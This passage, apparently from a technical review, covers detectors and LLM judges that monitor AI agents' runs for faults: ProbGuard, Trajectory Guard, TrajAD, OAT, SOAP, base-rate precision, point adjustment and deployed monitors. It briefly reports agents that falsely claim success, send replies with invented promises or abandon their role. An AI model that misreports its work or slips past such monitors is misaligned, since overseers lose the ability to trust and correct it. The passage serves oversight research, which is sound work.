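A monitor can also combine learned behaviour with written rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents one that learns how an agent usually behaves but relies on experts to define what is dangerous. For a household robot, the experts might choose conditions such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of conditions is a state, and the monitor uses past runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. In one example, when a robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

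The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, and raises an alarm if this chance falls below a threshold. Suppose robots that leave the kitchen with the stove on reach an unsafe state 30% of the time. Their chance of staying safe is 0.7, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 raises the alarm as soon as the robot leaves, while it can still turn back. The monitor would do this even if robots left the stove on every day, because it detects danger rather than unusual behaviour.

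In simulated driving, the monitor warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In household tasks, telling the agent to reconsider after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks.

ProbGuard depends on the experts' conditions. *Automata from Agent Traces* tests it on five datasets without such conditions, using the activity symbols as states and treating those most common in failed runs as unsafe. ProbGuard's average AUC for predicting failure was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the paper's own classifier, which had more information about each run.

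## Can a detector judge what an LLM agent's steps mean?

Suppose a customer returns an €80 item and the shop's policy deducts a €12 restocking fee. A customer-service agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks that the item is eligible, issues a refund and replies, but it refunds €80 instead of €68. The agent used the right tools in the right order, so a state machine like those in the previous section would accept the run. To find the mistake, a detector has to compare the refund with the policy. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls it "argument blindness" when language models comparing agents' runs miss wrong values of this kind.

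To account for the meaning of steps, TraceAegis uses a language model to check runs against learned conditions. Other detectors turn the text of each step into numbers, learn from runs with inserted mistakes, or prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the run.

### How averaging hides a bad step

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "cancel the order" should be closer to "stop the purchase" than to "play some music". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when they are drawn as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

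The simplest way to score a run is to embed every step, average the embeddings and look for unusual averages. For example, a run might have ten steps, nine ordinary and one odd, with each step embedded as only two numbers.

| | Embedding | Similarity to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Odd step | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Average of the whole run | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.994 |

The odd step is at right angles to the others, but the average is only about 6 degrees away from an ordinary step. In real runs, ordinary steps also differ from each other, and those differences could easily move the average by more than 6 degrees.

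*Trajectory Guard* reports poor results for three detectors that used averaged embeddings. A variational autoencoder scored an F1 of 0.69, a one-class support vector machine scored 0.55, and an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a case from the rest, scored 0.53. Flagging every run in the test set would have scored 0.63.

### Matching a run to its task

*Trajectory Guard* therefore keeps the steps in order and compares them with the task. One network compresses the task's embedding into 128 numbers. Another, a recurrent network called a GRU, takes in the step embeddings one at a time and also compresses the sequence into 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the sequence from these numbers.

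Training minimises the sum of a contrastive loss and half of a reconstruction loss. The contrastive loss is

max(0, *d*(task, its own run) − *d*(task, another task's run) + 1)

where *d* is the distance between two compressed lists. If a task is 0.4 from its own run and 1.1 from another task's run, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero only when the other run is at least 1 further away. The reconstruction loss works as it does for telemetry, so a sequence with unfamiliar steps or an unfamiliar order should have a large error. On validation data, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss alone 0.75 and the two together 0.92.

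The networks learned from 5,752 valid runs. The test anomalies are other valid runs into which GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new applications to download. The table compares the detector with language-model judges, general-purpose models that get the task and the run in a prompt and return a verdict. RAS-Eval contains runs from a security benchmark, and Who&When contains failed runs by groups of agents.

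| Detector | F1, inserted anomalies | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

The F1 of 0.92 combines 0.88 on one dataset with 0.94 on another. Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the best judges and at least 17 times as fast, which matters if the detector has to approve every plan before the agent carries it out.

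But the inserted anomalies may be easier to find than real ones. GPT-5 added steps instead of replacing them, so the anomalous runs are longer than the originals, and a detector could learn something from length alone. The recall figures on the other two datasets are also hard to interpret, because neither dataset contained normal runs and a detector that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. The detector may also have flagged some runs by groups of agents because they look different from the training runs.

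The detector also did worse on long runs. F1 was 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps but 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, because the network has to fit every sequence into 128 numbers, however long it is. The detector would probably also miss the wrong refund, because "Refund €80" and "refund €68" have nearly the same embedding, and the sequences contain only the agent's actions, not the policy text that a tool returned.

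### Learning from inserted mistakes

TrajAD, Liu and colleagues' detector, uses a language model trained to find mistakes. The model was trained on the correct and faulty runs described in the first section. These runs cover five areas, including coding, web browsing and household robotics. The inserted mistakes include wrong tools, wrong arguments, flawed reasoning and pointless loops. In other runs, the researchers made the task impossible, for instance by removing a tool, or announced that it was already finished, and had the agent continue anyway.

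The researchers chose the step for each mistake, usually in the middle of the run, so they knew its location without human labelling. In a sample of 500, reviewers agreed with the labelled step 94.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to output a verdict and the number of the faulty step. They counted the step number as correct only if the model's description of the mistake resembled the real one. Earlier, when they scored only the step number, models got up to about 71.5%, often by guessing the number without finding the mistake. The table shows the results in per cent, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for anomalies and normal runs.

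| Model | Macro-F1 | Mistake located |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.4 | 5.5 |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3 4B) | 81.8 | 53.8 |

Training clearly helped, but the comparison included no large models, so it does not show that general-purpose models need special training for this task. When household robotics was left out of the training data, TrajAD still detected anomalies there almost as well, with a macro-F1 of 83.1 instead of 83.8, but its score for locating them fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The ability to detect anomalies seems to carry over to new tasks better than the ability to locate them.

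The location of a mistake matters because it determines where the agent restarts. TrajAD is meant to check the run every few steps, and if it finds a mistake at step 5, the agent goes back to the state after step 4 and tries again instead of repeating the whole task. But if the mistake was really at step 3, the second attempt starts with the mistake already made. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, also can't be undone. Liu and colleagues tested detection and location but not whether rolling back helped agents finish their tasks.

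### Finding where a real failure began

Natural failures take a long time to label. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), experts spent about 85 hours labeling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or 28 minutes per run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) notes that many benchmarks contain synthetic failures instead.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a detector, OAT, on successful runs, so they don't need labelled mistakes. OAT represents each step with an embedding taken from inside a language model that has processed the task and all earlier steps. The embedding of a refund can therefore depend on the policy that came before it. A small network learns how embeddings develop over successful runs, and a step's anomaly score is the squared distance between its embedding and the network's reconstruction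 of it.

Trained on about 80 successful runs, OAT reached an F1 of 0.435 at finding the steps that contributed to 88 failures. GPT-5 reached 0.181, less than the 0.255 for choosing one step at random. F1 depends partly on how many steps a method flags, but AUC does not. No method had a high AUC. OAT reached 0.629, not much more than the 0.589 for a simple isolation forest that scored each step separately, and GPT-5 reached 0.515.

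OAT took about a second per run, or 7 milliseconds if the embeddings were already computed, while GPT-5 took 40 seconds. But Yeh and colleagues tested OAT only on runs that had failed. They set its threshold to flag about 20% of the steps in successful runs, so a successful run of ten steps would have two false alarms on average. In this form, OAT can help an engineer who already knows that a run failed, but it can't monitor agents by itself.

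The most unusual step is often not the first mistake. In one run described by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. The click looks ordinary, while the recovery attempts look strange. Their method, SOAP, deals with this by passing part of each score back to earlier steps:

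adjusted score = own score + *γ* × weighted average score of later steps

The weights are the attention that a language model gives to the earlier step when it processes each later one. Suppose the click has a score of 3 and a failed retry at the end of the run has a score of 4. If the retry is the only later step and *γ* is 0.5, the click's adjusted score is 5. The retry's score stays at 4 because no steps follow it, so the click now ranks first.

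The table shows how often each method picked the right step, in per cent. ErrorProbe is a prompting method, used here with GPT-4o. StepFinder, like TrajAD, learns from runs with inserted mistakes.

| Failed runs | SOAP | ErrorProbe | OAT | StepFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed agents | 47.6 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Who&When, hand-designed agents | 34.5 | 21.8 | 10.1 | 13.3 |
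| Correct-Error | 61.8 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 23.2 | 28.3 | 18.8 | 6.7 |

SOAP was the best of these on four of the five test sets, but it used some labelled runs to choose its settings, and every set except Correct-Error had only about 30 to 60 runs. StepFinder's low scores are a bad sign for TrajAD, because they suggest a model can learn to find inserted mistakes without becoming good at finding natural ones.

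Current general-purpose models are much better than older ones at naming the decisive step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 126 of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.2% to 50.0% over repeated attempts. A random choice would be right 11.9% of the time. The models still miss the step in at least half of the runs, even though they are told in advance that each run failed.

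Other datasets are harder. On seven of them, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% when a model is asked directly and 34.1% when a procedure tracks each error through the run. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), models read 275 traces covering ten types of runtime fault. The best results were 24.8% for naming the fault type and 31% for naming the component where it occurred.

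### What a judge needs to see

Some of these errors are due to missing information. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-service desk with a scripted agent that makes no mistakes of its own, then inserted one fault at a time. One judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, while another received every step and was told to check each one. Both used Qwen2.5 14B, a small and fairly old model.

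| Runs | Flagged from the reply | Flagged from all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged | 109 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Agent stops too early | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Reply contains an invented promise | 25 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| No fault | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The judge detected none of the skipped eligibility checks, even though its 109 flags in the first row give a recall of 55%. Each run with a skipped check had exactly the same reply as its fault-free original, and the judge flagged both or neither. A better model would not help, because the reply does not contain the necessary information. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of fault-free originals flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged, which gives zero here.

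The step-checking judge's perfect score in the first row applies to simple faults in a short, fixed procedure. Mohammadi also had a real language model run the desk for 60 cases. The judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that broke a rule or ended wrongly. In the other 7, the agent had stopped early with a reply that read like a solution.

Judges can also collect evidence by running checks before they give a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys such judges. In the refund example, one could look up the payment instead of relying on the agent's reply. Long traces may need a similar approach. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the trace as a file, with tools to search it.

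*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests to work out why a coding agent failed. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between the people themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Running code did not help every model.

### Cost and consistency

A judge has to process the whole trace for every verdict, and it often writes a long analysis. GPT-5 produced about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run in the study by Yeh and colleagues. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote takes even more computation. In Mohammadi's experiment, three votes raised the time per run from 10 to 30 seconds with no measurable gain, because the judge mostly repeated the same mistakes.

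A judge's verdict can also change when the trace does not. After an update to the software that ran the model, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of 400 runs, while the judge that checked every step did so on 392. Irrelevant details seem more likely to change a judge's verdict when it has too little evidence.

Simple agreement rates can hide poor judgement. Elkoussy and Perez asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether tool results supported agents' answers, and compared its verdicts with a formal check. The model and the formal check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the model accepted only 6.4% of answers and the formal check 20.9%, so random verdicts at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. One therefore can't replace the other, though the result doesn't show which was wrong.

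The choice of model and prompt also affects how well a judge works, but there is no reliable way to choose them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by phone agents, and no method was always best. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of agents that falsely report success in customer-service tasks, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies had an AUC above 0.65.

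### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

A judge can give a reason for its verdict in plain language, which an anomaly score lacks. An operator who reads "the refund exceeds the amount the policy allows" knows what to check. But the model generates the reason as it does any other text, and the reason may not describe what determined the verdict.

One of Mohammadi's faulty replies told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the trace. The step-checking judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It passed 41 of the 50 runs with invented promises, and in 11 of those its reasoning mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A detailed explanation therefore does not prove that the judge compared each statement with the evidence.

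*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested judges' reasons directly. The judges compared two summaries of a document, each labeled to show whether a language model had written it. Swapping the labels or adding meaningless badges changed both the rankings and the explanations, although the summaries were the same. The judges were more stable when they had to write down evidence with quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The study did not cover agent traces, but an engineer could run the same test on them by changing the name of the agent's model and checking whether the verdict changes.

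Asking another model whether the reason is correct may not help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tried this with explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three judges, including GPT-6 Luna, rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, and their ratings hardly distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. GPT-6 Luna did much better, with an AUC of 0.97, on the more concrete question of whether following the explanation would get the request approved.

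For an agent's trace, a comparable question is whether correcting the named step would remove the fault. An engineer can often test this without consulting another model. If a judge flags the €80 refund, the engineer can change the amount to €68, update the tool's result to match, and run the judge again. If the judge still flags the run for the same reason, the amount did not determine its verdict.

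## How far can reported detection scores be trusted?

*TraceAegis*, which checks an LLM agent's tool calls against rules learned from normal runs, did best on the clinic's agent, with a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963. This means about 97 of every 100 alarms in the test were real. But about half of the test runs were anomalous, so precision would be far lower in ordinary use, where anomalies are rarer.

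### When anomalies are rare

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Anomalous runs that raise an alarm make up a share *rb* of all runs, and normal runs that raise one make up a share *f*(1 − *b*). Bayes' rule then gives

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The false positive rate, *f*, follows from the paper's other figures. TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 anomalous runs. Its precision was 0.967, so it raised about 299 alarms, about 10 of them false. The reported accuracy of 0.965 is consistent with a test set containing about 300 normal runs, so *f* is about 10/300, or 3.3%. The table shows how precision changes as anomalies become rarer, if recall and *f* stay the same. These values are calculated from the published figures, and nobody has measured them on a working agent.

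| Share of runs that are anomalous | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

If 1 run in 1,000 were anomalous, the clinic would get about 96 real alarms and 3,330 false ones in every 100,000 runs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.096%, or one false alarm in 1,040 normal runs, which is about 35 times lower than the rate in the test.

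A test with 300 normal runs is also too small to show that the false-alarm rate is that low. If a detector raised no false alarms in 300 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Researchers would need about 3,100 normal runs with no false alarms to show the lower rate.

The true base rate for agents is unknown, and 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. In the technology company's exercise, where testers attacked the agent, 14 of 1,087 tool responses (1.3%) contained clearly abnormal instructions. The rate is presumably lower in ordinary use.

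A detector with a higher F1 on a balanced test set can be the worse choice when anomalies are rare. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis had a slightly higher F1 with DeepSeek V3 than with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the same calculation for rare anomalies ranks Gemini 2.0 Flash higher.

| Model | F1 in the test | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.932 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
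| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.922 | 1.0% | 8.0% |

Gemini's 1.0% comes from about three false alarms, so its advantage is uncertain. But an engineer who saw only F1 on a balanced test set would not know that Gemini might have an advantage.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that when computer intrusions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector's false positive rate is low. In a hypothetical example, a small site produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Raising recall hardly helps, because normal records so heavily outnumber intrusion records.

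Axelsson also cites research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggests that most of them lose all trust in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false, so the target of 0.096% is lenient.

### Point adjustment

A second problem with many published telemetry scores is how researchers count correct detections. An anomaly in telemetry usually lasts for many readings, and an operator may need only one alarm to notice it. Researchers therefore often use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomalous segment as correctly flagged if the detector flags at least one of them. They still count false alarms one reading at a time.

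If a recording of 2,000 readings contains one anomalous segment of 100, a detector that ignores the data and flags each reading with a probability of 3% will flag, on average, 3 readings inside the segment and 57 outside it. Its chance of flagging at least one reading in the segment is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| | Anomalous readings counted as flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
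|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 3 | 57 | 5% | 3% | 0.04 |
| With adjustment | 100 | 57 | 64% | 100% | 0.78 |

Longer anomalies make the effect stronger, because a random detector can hit them by flagging a smaller share of readings. If the recording and the segment are both ten times as long, a detector that randomly flags 0.5% of readings hits the segment 99% of the time and gets an adjusted F1 of about 0.95.

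In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this on five standard datasets. They compared seven published detectors with random anomaly scores and with a trivial score that just measures how large the readings in the window are. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best detector, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Size of readings, unadjusted | Best detector, unadjusted |
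|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment plant (SWaT) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.57 |
| Curiosity rover (MSL) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.217 |
| NASA satellite (SMAP) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random anomaly scores beat every detector on four of the five datasets. The exception is the server data, where anomalies last only 90 readings on average. Without point adjustment, the best detectors were clearly better than random scores on most datasets, but often only slightly better than a baseline that uses the size of the readings as the anomaly score. On the rover data, all seven detectors were worse than that baseline. OmniAnomaly, the detector that Rhijnsburger applied to the barn robot, had an F1 of 0.899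 on the rover data with point adjustment and 0.207 without it.

Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise, PA%K, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of them. On the water treatment data, the F1 averaged over all values of K was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random numbers.

Sentinel's average F1 of 88.62% is on four of the same datasets plus eBay's servers, so it matters whether the figure is adjusted. Villaboni and colleagues call the metric "F1-Score" and do not mention point adjustment. The circumstantial evidence suggests that they used it:

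- *FITS* (2023) describes a detector tested on the same five datasets and compared with TimesNet, and states that it uses point adjustment.
- Two of the TimesNet scores in the Sentinel study, 85.81 and 85.15, are identical to those in *TVNet* (2025), so the study probably follows the usual procedure for these datasets.
- Sentinel scored 81.31% on the rover data, where none of the seven detectors that Kim and colleagues tested got above 22% without adjustment.

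When scores were adjusted, random numbers did better than Sentinel on the rover, satellite and water treatment plant datasets. Kim and colleagues gave the random numbers the best possible threshold, so the comparison may be slightly unfair. Even so, the adjusted scores would not be evidence that Sentinel can detect anomalies on those three datasets.

TimesNet scores much lower elsewhere. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that the model's F1 on single-variable series is 0.24 in the public ranking of TSB-AD, a newer benchmark. Careful tuning raised it to 0.44.

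### Newer benchmarks and metrics

TSB-AD was a response to these problems. It has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and according to *PaAno* (2026), its developers corrected inconsistent labels and chose more realistic mixes of anomalies. Under the procedure described in *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), researchers choose their settings on 68 series and report results on 530 others, so they cannot tune a detector on the series used to score it.

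The benchmark's main metric, VUS-PR, doesn't require anyone to pick a threshold or a margin. It is the area under the precision–recall curve, calculated across all possible thresholds and averaged over wider and wider margins around each labelled anomaly. The margins give partial credit to an alarm slightly before or after the anomaly.

Scores on this benchmark are much lower than the earlier ones. On the series with several variables, *LEAP* (2026) lists 0.48 as the best published VUS-PR for any family of detectors, and 0.41 for the best forecasting neural network. VUS-PR and F1 are different measures, so the drop from 0.9 does not directly measure how inflated the old scores were. *LEAP* also warns against reading much into small differences, because the results come from different implementations.

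A fair metric can still give an unfair result if researchers try many times and report the best attempt. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with no-skill detectors, most of which output some form of random numbers. On 250 series with one anomaly each, Lyu counted how often the no-skill detectors scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
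|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

AUC is unreliable on this benchmark because each series has only one anomalous segment. A random score that happens to be high during that segment gets a high AUC, and enough random attempts will produce one. High precision is harder to get by chance, because anomalies typically make up only 0.34% of these series and even a lucky random detector flags many normal readings. But VUS-PR, which uses precision, can also be inflated by chance. On one of the other benchmarks, the best of 41 random attempts came close to the real detectors on 25% of series.

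The same caution applies to any AUC based on very few anomalies, such as the one from the water drone's single anomalous day. Many researchers try several random seeds or network sizes and publish the best result. Lyu recommends that they report how many attempts they made.

The choice of metric can also change which detector ranks first. Lyu found that the top detector depended on which of the newer metrics was used on 84% of series, although the study compared only six detectors and their overall order was fairly stable. VUS-PR also has practical drawbacks. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that computing the VUS metrics for 32 detectors on 870 series took more than seven and a half hours. It also criticises VUS for applying the same margins to a brief spike and a long fault.

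### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

Researchers often choose a detection threshold using the anomalies they are testing on, which an operator can't do because the threshold has to be set before the anomalies happen. Kim and colleagues found that existing studies either inspected the test data first or used whichever threshold gave the best F1. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises point adjustment, also defines its F1 as the maximum over all thresholds. That maximum is an upper limit on the F1 an operator could get.

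A threshold can depend on the test data even if researchers never look at the labels. *RATFM* (2025) sets its threshold at the mean of all anomaly scores in the test data plus three standard deviations. This works offline, but an online detector cannot compute that threshold because it depends on scores for data that has not arrived yet.

### Easy anomalies and familiar runs

Anomalies created by researchers can contain clues that real ones would not. In the TraceAegis data, normal runs of the clinic agent average 4.67 tool calls, compared with 3.41 for runs with a malicious sequence and 6.63 for runs with the wrong content. A detector could therefore identify some of the anomalies just by counting calls, but the paper reports no baseline that does this. StepFinder was trained on inserted mistakes and performed poorly on natural failures, which suggests that the difference between artificial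 and natural anomalies matters.

Standard telemetry datasets also contain anomalies that are easy to detect. Kim and colleagues note that most are sudden jumps in a sensor's value, so the size of the readings works well as an anomaly score. They cite Wu and Keogh, who found that a single line of code was enough to detect the anomalies in some datasets. Labels can also make scores too low. Some readings labelled anomalous in the water treatment data look just like normal ones, and a detector loses points for missing them.

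A test can also be too easy because its data nearly duplicates the training data. If researchers randomly split overlapping windows from a recording into training and test sets, a 50-reading test window may share 49 readings with a training window. The random split of the HDFS software logs that Xiao and colleagues examined had the same problem. Keeping each day, run or task entirely on one side of the split avoids most of this. For LLM agents, it would also make sense to keep all runs of the same task together, including those by different models.

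Some tests, including two of those for Trajectory Guard, leave out normal runs altogether, so they cannot measure false alarms.

### Late alarms

Suppose a robot's wheel jams for 100 seconds. With point adjustment, a detector gets the same credit for raising its alarm in the last second as in the first, even though the motor may have burnt out before the later alarm.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* describes two ways to penalize late detection. One counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within the first *k* readings of the anomalous segment. The other gives credit only for the part of the segment after the first correct alarm, so late detection lowers recall. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead gives less credit the longer the detector takes to raise an alarm.

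Newer metrics can be even more lenient. Lyu shifted otherwise correct detections in time and found that affiliation F1 stayed near its maximum when the detections were off by four times the anomaly's length. For the jammed wheel, that would be nearly seven minutes. VUS-PR tolerated a shift of only half the anomaly's length. Neither metric gives the delay in seconds, which an operator needs to know. Villaboni and colleagues left measures of timeliness to future work.

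### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold from normal runs alone and limit how often new normal runs will exceed it. FAIL-Detect, the failure detector for robot arms, uses a version that changes during the task. The simplest version gives each run one score, such as its highest, and works as follows:

1. Score *n* normal runs that the detector did not train on.
2. Choose an acceptable false positive rate *α*.
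3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 normal runs and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next normal run comes from the same conditions as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, good or bad.

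Limiting the false positive rate to a low level requires many normal runs. A limit of 0.096%, which TraceAegis would need at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, requires at least 1,036. The limit applies to the average rate over all the sets of runs an engineer might have collected, so the rate for any one set can be higher. With 999 runs and the highest score as the threshold, the expected rate is 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the actual rate is above 0.3%.

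The guarantee also does not cover recall. It holds even for a detector that scores runs at random, which would flag anomalous runs no more often than normal ones.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer holds after drift, because new runs come from different conditions than the runs used to set the threshold. The parcel robot's average torque over a window is normally 2.0 N·m, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these averages follow a Gaussian, a threshold of 2.7 flags about 1% of normal windows. If new tyres raise the mean to 2.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, it flags about 9%.

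In *When Model Meets New Normals*, Kim, Park and Choo (2023) point out that normal behaviour often differs between the training and test portions of anomaly datasets. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes fixed thresholds as brittle when operating conditions change.

An engineer can recalculate the threshold from recent scores, but *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) warns that noise may then shift it unnecessarily. The conformal argument also holds only if the recent runs are normal, and possibly nobody has checked that they are.

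### What a study should report

To judge whether a detector is worth installing, an operator needs the following from a study:

- The number of normal runs in the test and the number of false alarms, per run and per hour of operation. With these and the recall, operators can calculate precision for their own base rate.
- Recall for each type of anomaly, and whether the anomalies were natural, staged or inserted.
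- The data used to choose the threshold and other settings, and how many configurations and random seeds the researchers tried.
- How the researchers separated training runs from test runs, and how the detector did on runs recorded after a change in the system.
- The exact definition of each metric, including any point adjustment, with the scores of random numbers and of a simple rule such as run length.
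- The average and longest delay before an alarm, next to the time an operator has to prevent damage.

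## What happens when detectors watch deployed agents?

Companies already use detectors to monitor deployed LLM agents, but they publish few of the figures an operator needs, such as recall and the number of false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from product documentation, tests by companies that sell monitoring, and reports on one serious incident in July 2026.

### Collecting the traces

Engineers often record agents' runs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. It divides a run into timed operations called spans. For the refund agent, one span might cover the whole conversation and contain a smaller span for each model or tool call. Every span has a name, a start time and an end time, and engineers can attach details such as a tool's arguments.

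A detector can count tool calls and check their order using only their names and times. To check whether an agent refunded the right amount, it also needs the text of the refund policy and the tool call, and such text can contain customers' addresses, medical details or passwords. Leaving this text out of the trace protects customers' privacy but limits the detector to checking the order, number and timing of calls.

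A company can also record tool calls at a gateway, a server that passes each request from an agent to its tools. This works even for agents whose code the company can't change. The gateway usually doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, and it misses any action that doesn't go through it.

The trace also has to be accurate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works relevant to tracing agents and found that few report any protection against changes to the record. It also lists auditing that respects privacy as an open problem.

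### Alarms after the action

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses OpenTelemetry records in three layers:

1. Statistical models and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
2. A slower analysis examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A detailed analysis looks at individual tool calls, their parameters and the state of the run.

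The service covers only agents built with Google's development kit and running on its platform. Companies can use it only if they share the text of prompts and responses. It looks for threats such as misused tools, abused permissions, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role, so it combines anomaly detection with a search for known threats.

The layers save money, but the later ones can't catch an anomalous session that the first one missed. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first layer forwards 90% of anomalous sessions and 5% of normal ones, and the later layers flag 90% of the anomalous sessions they receive and 10% of the normal ones. The whole system then catches 81% of anomalous sessions and flags 0.5% of normal ones.

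The service analyses sessions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. This avoids slowing the agent down, but an alarm may come after the action. For example, an agent could email a customer's records to a stranger before anyone learns of it.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, a language model, also reviewed each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

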